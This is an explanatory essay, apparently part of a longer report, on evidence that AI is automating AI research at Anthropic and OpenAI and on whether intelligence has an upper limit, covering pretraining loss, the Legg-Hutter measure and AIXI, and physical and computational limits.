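### What Anthropic and OpenAI have counted

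Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work on their own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. In March, AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, but people were still closely involved in almost all of its research and development work.

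OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how long the company's coding agents ran. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the staff worked. Running time measures input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that solves the problem in the same time.

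OpenAI also judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finish tasks from researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

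| What the company counted | Company | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code written by AI | Anthropic | a few percent (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Research and development work done with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished without help | OpenAI | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
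| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours finished without help | OpenAI | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | OpenAI | over $600 (mid-August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

The growth in spending fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, though some of the growth may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

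Success varies widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. The success rates and human working times are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

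Outside tests also find uneven abilities. METR published an update in November 2026 whose title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of its tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Baig and colleagues' finding that AI systems judge research proposals poorly. However, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were, at least in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work.

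### Why a share of tasks is not a rate of progress

OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Avoiding hopeless tasks would raise the rate even if the agents were no better, while choosing more ambitious tasks can keep it flat as the agents improve. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work as a whole, but it doesn't translate directly into speed either. If AI did 26% of a project instantly, the project would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If people still do 100 units of work and agents add 35 units of extra experiments, AI does 26% of the total, but progress speeds up only if those experiments were worth running. However, the figure could understate AI's effect, because it leaves out AI's help with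 work that people supervise closely.

OpenAI's researchers also answered a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, which is more informative about speed. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. The speedup can be estimated by assuming that, at these points, the researcher would be indifferent between keeping the agents and keeping the staff or compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input, which leaves one-third for labour. Losing 40% of the staff would then cut research to 0.6^(1/3), or 84%, of its previous level, so agents that exactly make up for this loss speed research up 1.19 times. The answer about compute implies a factor of 1.27.

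These are rough inferences from a hypothetical trade, but they are close to the figure of 1.15 to 1.2 times in *My picture of the present in AI*. They suggest a fairly modest gain at a company where agents run for several times as many hours as staff work. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown.

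Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up research applies only to the time it was measured. Progress keeps accelerating only if each better model increases the speed-up enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

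loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every p is ¼, the loss is 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, in this case 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicts better can also compress text into fewer bits.

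In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that this training produces. The post also gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of the training data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. The calculation leaves out a more advanced internal model that also appears in OpenAI's data.

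A sevenfold change in the slope of this graph doesn't mean the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold, because loss omits everything a model learns after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

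Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They also think it plausible that further post-training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the feedback could become much stronger without any further fall in loss.

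Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to contain more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later acceleration would look larger.

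Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. In a December research note, METR hypothesized that the difference arises because models vary in how much they gain from producing many tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss tests one prediction at a time, whereas a capability test may let a model reason at length before it answers.

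### Feedback or delayed human research

Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI would then have been able to apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power that its earlier training runs had not used. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but argues that METR should have included it as the baseline for judging others.

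The list of models partly supports gw. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss similar to the much later GPT-5.5's. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI's main models to a level that its larger model had already reached.

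The timing also makes it unlikely that AI agents started the acceleration. Loss began to fall faster in February 2026, in models that researchers must have designed earlier. At the beginning of that year, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and the agents' running time did not overtake human working time until June. Agents could still have contributed to the later part of the fall. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare computing power, whereas it should continue or steepen if AI feedback has taken over.

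Some of the backlog may have consisted of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The largest model used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26, so the result may not hold for leading systems. If it does, the share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor guide to its effect on pre-training, which would depend more on whether AI can find, filter or write better training data.

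METR found that progress on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from reasoning models rather than coding agents. Reasoning models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced them in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, which could be the same improvement arriving a year later.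 The leading edge of AI is not now advancing four times as fast as before, as it should be if reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025.

Epoch AI's data fit this account. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that its main capability index had risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

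Neither sceptical explanation covers both companies, because later reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's falling loss and a backlog in OpenAI's pre-training cannot explain Anthropic's acceleration. AI assistance is a simpler explanation in that it could apply to both. But Anthropic's acceleration began about five months before March 2026, and even in March AI was completing only 1% of the company's research and development work under high-level supervision. If AI caused the early acceleration, it must have done so mainly by helping people who were still closely involved in the work, for example by writing their code.

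In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Todd also looked at the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, because each chip becomes more useful. There were signs of a rise, but growing demand for AI products could also cause one.

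### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes its own discoveries. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

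The study is better evidence of how these researchers reason than of how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Field developed the themes by reading the transcripts, and Claude, an AI system, sorted participants' positions into categories for some of the results. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported.

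Chan and 21 colleagues published their warning in September 2026, a year after those interviews. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern deep learning, along with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judged that AI had not yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. By mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

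The paper calls on governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their research, to develop ways of steering or constraining an explosion, and to prepare society for one. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would help to separate the effect of AI from that of more chips. Senior figures at two leading companies thus supported the idea of mandatory disclosure by their own industry. Their support adds less to the evidence for an explosion, because the paper relies on the same limited estimates of r and the same company figures as the rest of the debate.

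Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Eth and Davidson's estimate of 30% to 60% is conditional on AI already being able to do all AI research and has no deadline, so it is not directly comparable with Erdil's 20%. Someone could accept both if they thought full automation was unlikely before 2029.

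## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Even if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates, an explosion in Good's sense is possible only if intelligence can rise far above the human level. Whether it can depends partly on what intelligence is. Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour but offered no formula for it, and proving that intelligence has a maximum requires an exact definition. The best-known formula comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

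### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and distilled them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. It has these parts:

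- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. A program would qualify, and so would a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
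- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

In one example, someone tosses two coins and an agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess, so the score rewards learning as well as knowledge.

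The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that produces the same four numbers followed by 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

Suppose only three environments existed. A specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the other two, where a generalist is mediocre.

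| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Less simple | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Score (weighted sum) | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The generalist scores 80 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

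### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score and named it AIXI. It initially treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats. No agent can score higher, because the score is an average over environments with the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions.

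Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, largely because of how it is defined. No environment gives a reward of more than 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Running speed scored from 0 to 1 would also have a maximum score, even if runners could keep getting faster.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that computable approximations improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an approximation can, in principle, come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses a version of the score in which distant rewards count for little, and an agent that looks up AIXI's early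 actions in a table. But nobody has a way to calculate the table's contents, and even with only two possible observations at each step, covering 100 steps would take more than 10^30 entries.

AIXI is also a strange ideal for machines with limited resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites the researcher Pei Wang's rival definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it fits this definition poorly. Ord notes that Chollet also defines intelligence by efficiency, meaning how well a system learns new abilities from limited inputs. Under such definitions, an upper limit on intelligence would be a limit on how much a system can do with its data and chips, and AIXI's unlimited calculations would be irrelevant.

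### Bounded scores and infinite ones

An upper limit on intelligence seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter (2012) tests this idea in *Can Intelligence Explode?* on worlds that consist of a single game. In a tic-tac-toe world, the most intelligent possible player never loses and wins whenever the opponent allows it. People can learn to play that well, and a computer a billion times faster cannot play better. Computing speed could therefore explode in such a world without intelligence doing so.

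Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. No existing computer can do this, so chess programs can keep improving for a long time without reaching perfect play. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Whether a program's improvement looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and a program has an intelligence of t at time t. The program's intelligence then rises steadily to 1, without an explosion. But on the scale 1/(1−t), the same program scores 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and reaches infinity at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an increase of 0.001 makes the program only slightly more intelligent wherever on the scale it occurs.

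Ord gives the example of reliability, which engineers commonly measure either by the share of tasks a system gets right or by the average time between failures. If the share reaches 100%, the time between failures becomes infinite, although nothing physically impossible has happened. Similarly, according to Ord, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would only mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

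The right scale depends on what the reliability is for. The last column of the table shows the chance of finishing a 1,000-step project if a single mistake ruins it and mistakes are independent.

| Steps done correctly | Steps per failure, on average | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
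| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99% |

From the second row to the fourth, the share of correct steps rises by less than one percentage point, but the system goes from almost never finishing the project to usually finishing it. Further gains hardly matter for a project of this length. A system close to a ceiling can therefore still become much more useful, but only at tasks long or delicate enough for its remaining errors to matter.

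The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's evidence that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess. Researchers usually measure chess strength with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every four years. Ord doubts there is an agreed way to decide which description is more natural.

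### An arbitrary choice in the formula

A program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. Changing the machine lengthens every shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two machines' languages. This makes little difference to the complexity of very long strings. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

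Leike and Hutter use this freedom to give AIXI a score near zero. They define AIXI with one machine and find its first action. They then construct a second machine on which a particular environment has such a short program that it receives, say, 99.9% of the weight. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the highest possible reward forever. When intelligence is measured with the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

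AIXI can also perform badly if the universal Turing machine that defines its prior is poorly chosen. The prior may assign a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to permanently low reward. AIXI then never departs from the policy, so it never gets evidence that the hypothesis is false. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration reduces this problem.

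Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI defines intelligence only relative to the chosen machine. With a suitable choice of machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They consider their examples unnatural, but nobody has found a convincing rule for separating natural machines from unnatural ones. The formula therefore gives a maximum score for each machine but no objective measure of how far humans are from it.

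### Ceilings that a real machine might reach

A self-improving system would probably stop well before any theoretical maximum. Ord lists several ceilings at which it could level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can lose a game that starts out unbalanced, and cannot predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so the best possible design would still have limited matter and energy for a long time.
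- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may get much less out of its computing power than some other method would.
- **Training data.** Some skills are hard to put into words, and developers may be unable to collect enough examples of them.
- **The starting point.** Shortcomings in the first AI may stall the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

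Progress stops at whichever limit it reaches first. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Two explosions could end at different levels if they began from different designs.

A ceiling may give little warning. In the standard model of growth towards a limit, which Ord uses as an example, capability A grows according to:

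dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/M)

If intelligence grows logistically toward a ceiling, its percentage growth rate declines slowly at first. The rate is 99% of its initial value when intelligence reaches 1% of the ceiling, 90% when it reaches 10%, and half when it reaches 50%. Rapid growth today is therefore compatible with a ceiling ten times or a million times the present level.

AI researchers have long worried that a poor starting point could trap a self-improving system. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers whether there is some level of learning ability beyond which a system can improve itself without limit, a question close to the one von Neumann raised about complexity. The experimental record was discouraging at the time, as programs such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko looked promising and then stopped making progress. There is also theoretical reason for doubt, because a system that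 learns quickly needs strong built-in assumptions about what to look for, and these limit what it can learn.

Hall nevertheless concludes that such a level exists. Individual scientists have short lives and limited memories, but the scientific community seems able to keep learning indefinitely. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that imitates the whole community. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the level of a single human brain. It is a weaker argument against any ceiling at all, because a few centuries of progress do not prove that progress will never end, and science has depended on new instruments as well as on thought.

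### Energy and distance

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of power can support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A device that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

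Hutter cites estimates that the brain's capacity is equivalent to 10^15 to 10^16 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. If each operation erased only one bit, Landauer's limit would allow a 20-watt device to do 700,000 to 7 million times as much computing as a brain. But an arithmetic step on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the advantage shrinks to 700 to 7,000 times. The brain estimates are also very rough, and they concern how much arithmetic a computer would need to match the brain, which may have little to do with how many bits neurons erase. However, Landauer's limit does not apply to computations that erase nothing, which are possible in theory.

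The comparison still makes it unlikely that brains are close to the physical limit for computing on 20 watts. A machine can also use more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Other physical limits are further away, such as Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy, both of which Genewein and colleagues mention. None of these is a limit on intelligence as such, since nobody knows how much more intelligent a well-designed machine would become with a thousand times as much computing.

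The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large machine can work together. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, and a one-gigahertz processor completes 67 million cycles in that time. A planet-wide machine would have to work more like an organisation with distant offices than like a single brain. Expansion into space would bring more resources, but even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth would eventually outpace it.

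### Chaos and missing data

Unpredictability could make extra intelligence less useful. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that errors in a forecast accumulate so quickly that beyond some point more computing power no longer helps, and that this places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of those measurements extends a useful forecast by only about ten days.

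*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that such limits exist but argues that humans may be far from them. Its main evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new type of missile by a certain date. The best participants, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Tetlock scored forecasts by their error, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

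The tournament shows that typical human forecasters could improve even without better data, but it does not show by how much. Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political forecasts found that experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggested that the task was impossible, because accidents can change the course of history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been born a girl, and no amount of analysis could have predicted their sex.

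Prediction is only one use of intelligence. Chaos limits planning more than it limits control, because a machine that observes and reacts quickly could often reach its goals in situations it could not have predicted far in advance. A pilot, for example, cannot forecast every gust of wind but can correct for each one as it comes.

Some questions stay open because the necessary data are missing. Suppose half the patients in a trial report their results, and 60% of those have recovered. The overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other patients recovered, to 80%, if all of them did. Even a more intelligent analyst cannot narrow this range without finding the missing patients or making an assumption about them. A similar gap arises whenever a doctor chooses between two treatments, because nobody observes what the other treatment would have done for the same patient.

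*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. If a recovery rate could be anywhere between 30% and 80%, a preference for simple explanations could pick out one value, but it would not make that value correct. Hutter argues that a machine that thinks faster while the world around it stays the same can reflect longer on each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from a fixed amount of information. Faster thinking may then bring little benefit until new observations arrive.

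### Problems that stay hard

For some problems, the work required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a million times faster can only handle problems about 20 units larger. Exponential growth in computing power then produces only linear gains in the size of the problems it can solve.

Many beliefs about which problems are this hard are conjectures, and an important one turned out to be false. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any combination of answers meets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, and a computer checked every step of OpenAI's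 proof. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

The refutation shows that the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT can grow more slowly than n, the number of variables, but this does not make 3-SAT easy. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a problem with 400 variables would take about a million steps instead of 2^400, but one with 10,000 variables would still take 2^100, which is beyond any existing computer. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is whether any method can solve 3-SAT in a running time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

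Other limits are theorems, so no discovery can remove them. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The result holds whether or not the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, and however P versus NP is resolved. It does not apply directly to ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size.

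A newer theorem limits the speed of matrix multiplication, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and that no method can do it in substantially fewer. Outside researchers have re-proved the method that reaches this exponent of 2.25, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, n^2.25 operations is about 32,000 times fewer than the schoolbook method needs, but 32 times more than the n^2 that many researchers had thought possible. An ultra-intelligent machine could not improve on the exponent, although it could look for designs that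 need fewer or smaller multiplications.

Hardness theorems restrict practical ability less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues point out that most of these limits concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the known limits of physics, logic and computation do not show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

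### How much room there is above humans

For Good's argument, how high the limit is matters less than how far it is above human intelligence. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would fall on their scale. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test is also hard to build, because a computer can only approach the true score by calculating for longer and longer.

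Hutter therefore takes seriously the possibility that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence. He observes that behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once researchers understood the person's goals. "Maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers", he writes, though he doubts it but cannot rule it out. If it were true, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so.

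The main reason to doubt that intelligence has a limit near the human level is that humans are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and nothing suggests that the series ends with humans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the objections of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who complains that believers in an intelligence explosion treat the human level as a special threshold without good reason. Walsh also thinks that a physical limit or computational complexity could prevent machines from becoming much more intelligent than people. His complaint applies equally to a limit just above the human level, since there is no particular reason why either constraint would take effect near the level that human evolution happened to reach.

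Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together. Computers can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person. Unlike brains, they can also use additional hardware to think faster or consider more possibilities at once. These advantages in speed and capacity would help little if real-world problems were like tic-tac-toe, but they matter to the extent that those problems resemble chess, where more search and memory keep improving the result.

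The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more direct evidence. Specialists had relied on the hypothesis for about a quarter of a century without finding the method that disproves it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models found the central idea without human input. The best human researchers had evidently not reached the limit of what was possible, at least in this part of mathematics. The refutation is evidence that machines can find things people miss, but since researchers posted simpler proofs within days, it is not evidence that machines can have ideas people could never understand.

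How far intelligence can improve on human performance probably varies by activity. People have already reached the limit in tic-tac-toe, and they may be close to it in predicting politics decades ahead, where the limit is low for any intelligence. The limit seems to be much higher in mathematics and programming. An intelligence explosion could therefore take machines far beyond humans in some fields and only slightly beyond them in others.

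Even a low limit on intelligence would not make humans safe from competition. Hutter notes that machines at the limit could differ from people in speed and access to information. If people were not far below the same limit, they could record what the machines did, replay it slowly and understand it, but by then the machines would have moved on. Hall calculates that a human-level AI running a thousand times as fast as a person could complete a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

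Hutter suggests that among agents close to maximum intelligence, a very small lead could determine survival or power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. He calls the analogy weak, but it can hold in contests where small advantages accumulate. A player with a 51% chance of winning each independent round will be ahead after 10,000 rounds about 98% of the time. No advantage accumulates between two perfect tic-tac-toe players, who draw every game. Starting positions can also matter more than skill, since a perfect chess player who begins without a queen can lose to a grandmaster.

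## How AI systems multiply

Even if machines never became much more intelligent than people, they could become far more numerous. How quickly that could happen depends on what it takes to make another one, which is very different for a program than for a robot.

### Copying the file and running the copy

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A network connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes. Storing the copy costs a few tens of dollars a month, whereas training the model may have cost hundreds of millions.

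Running a copy of a model costs more than making one, because it requires chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and those chips use electricity for every word they produce. One loaded set of weights can serve many users at once, so counting weight files is a poor way to estimate how many systems are running. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Sessions may share weights, but each has its own instructions and record of what it has done so far. An operator can start a thousand sessions and end them all within a few hours.

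The supply of chips and power determines how many AI systems can run. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If each system needed a great deal of computing, only a few could run, and the world just after their invention would look much as it did before. There might be hundreds of millions if each needed little. A hundred million systems as productive as typical American workers would come close to doubling the US workforce.

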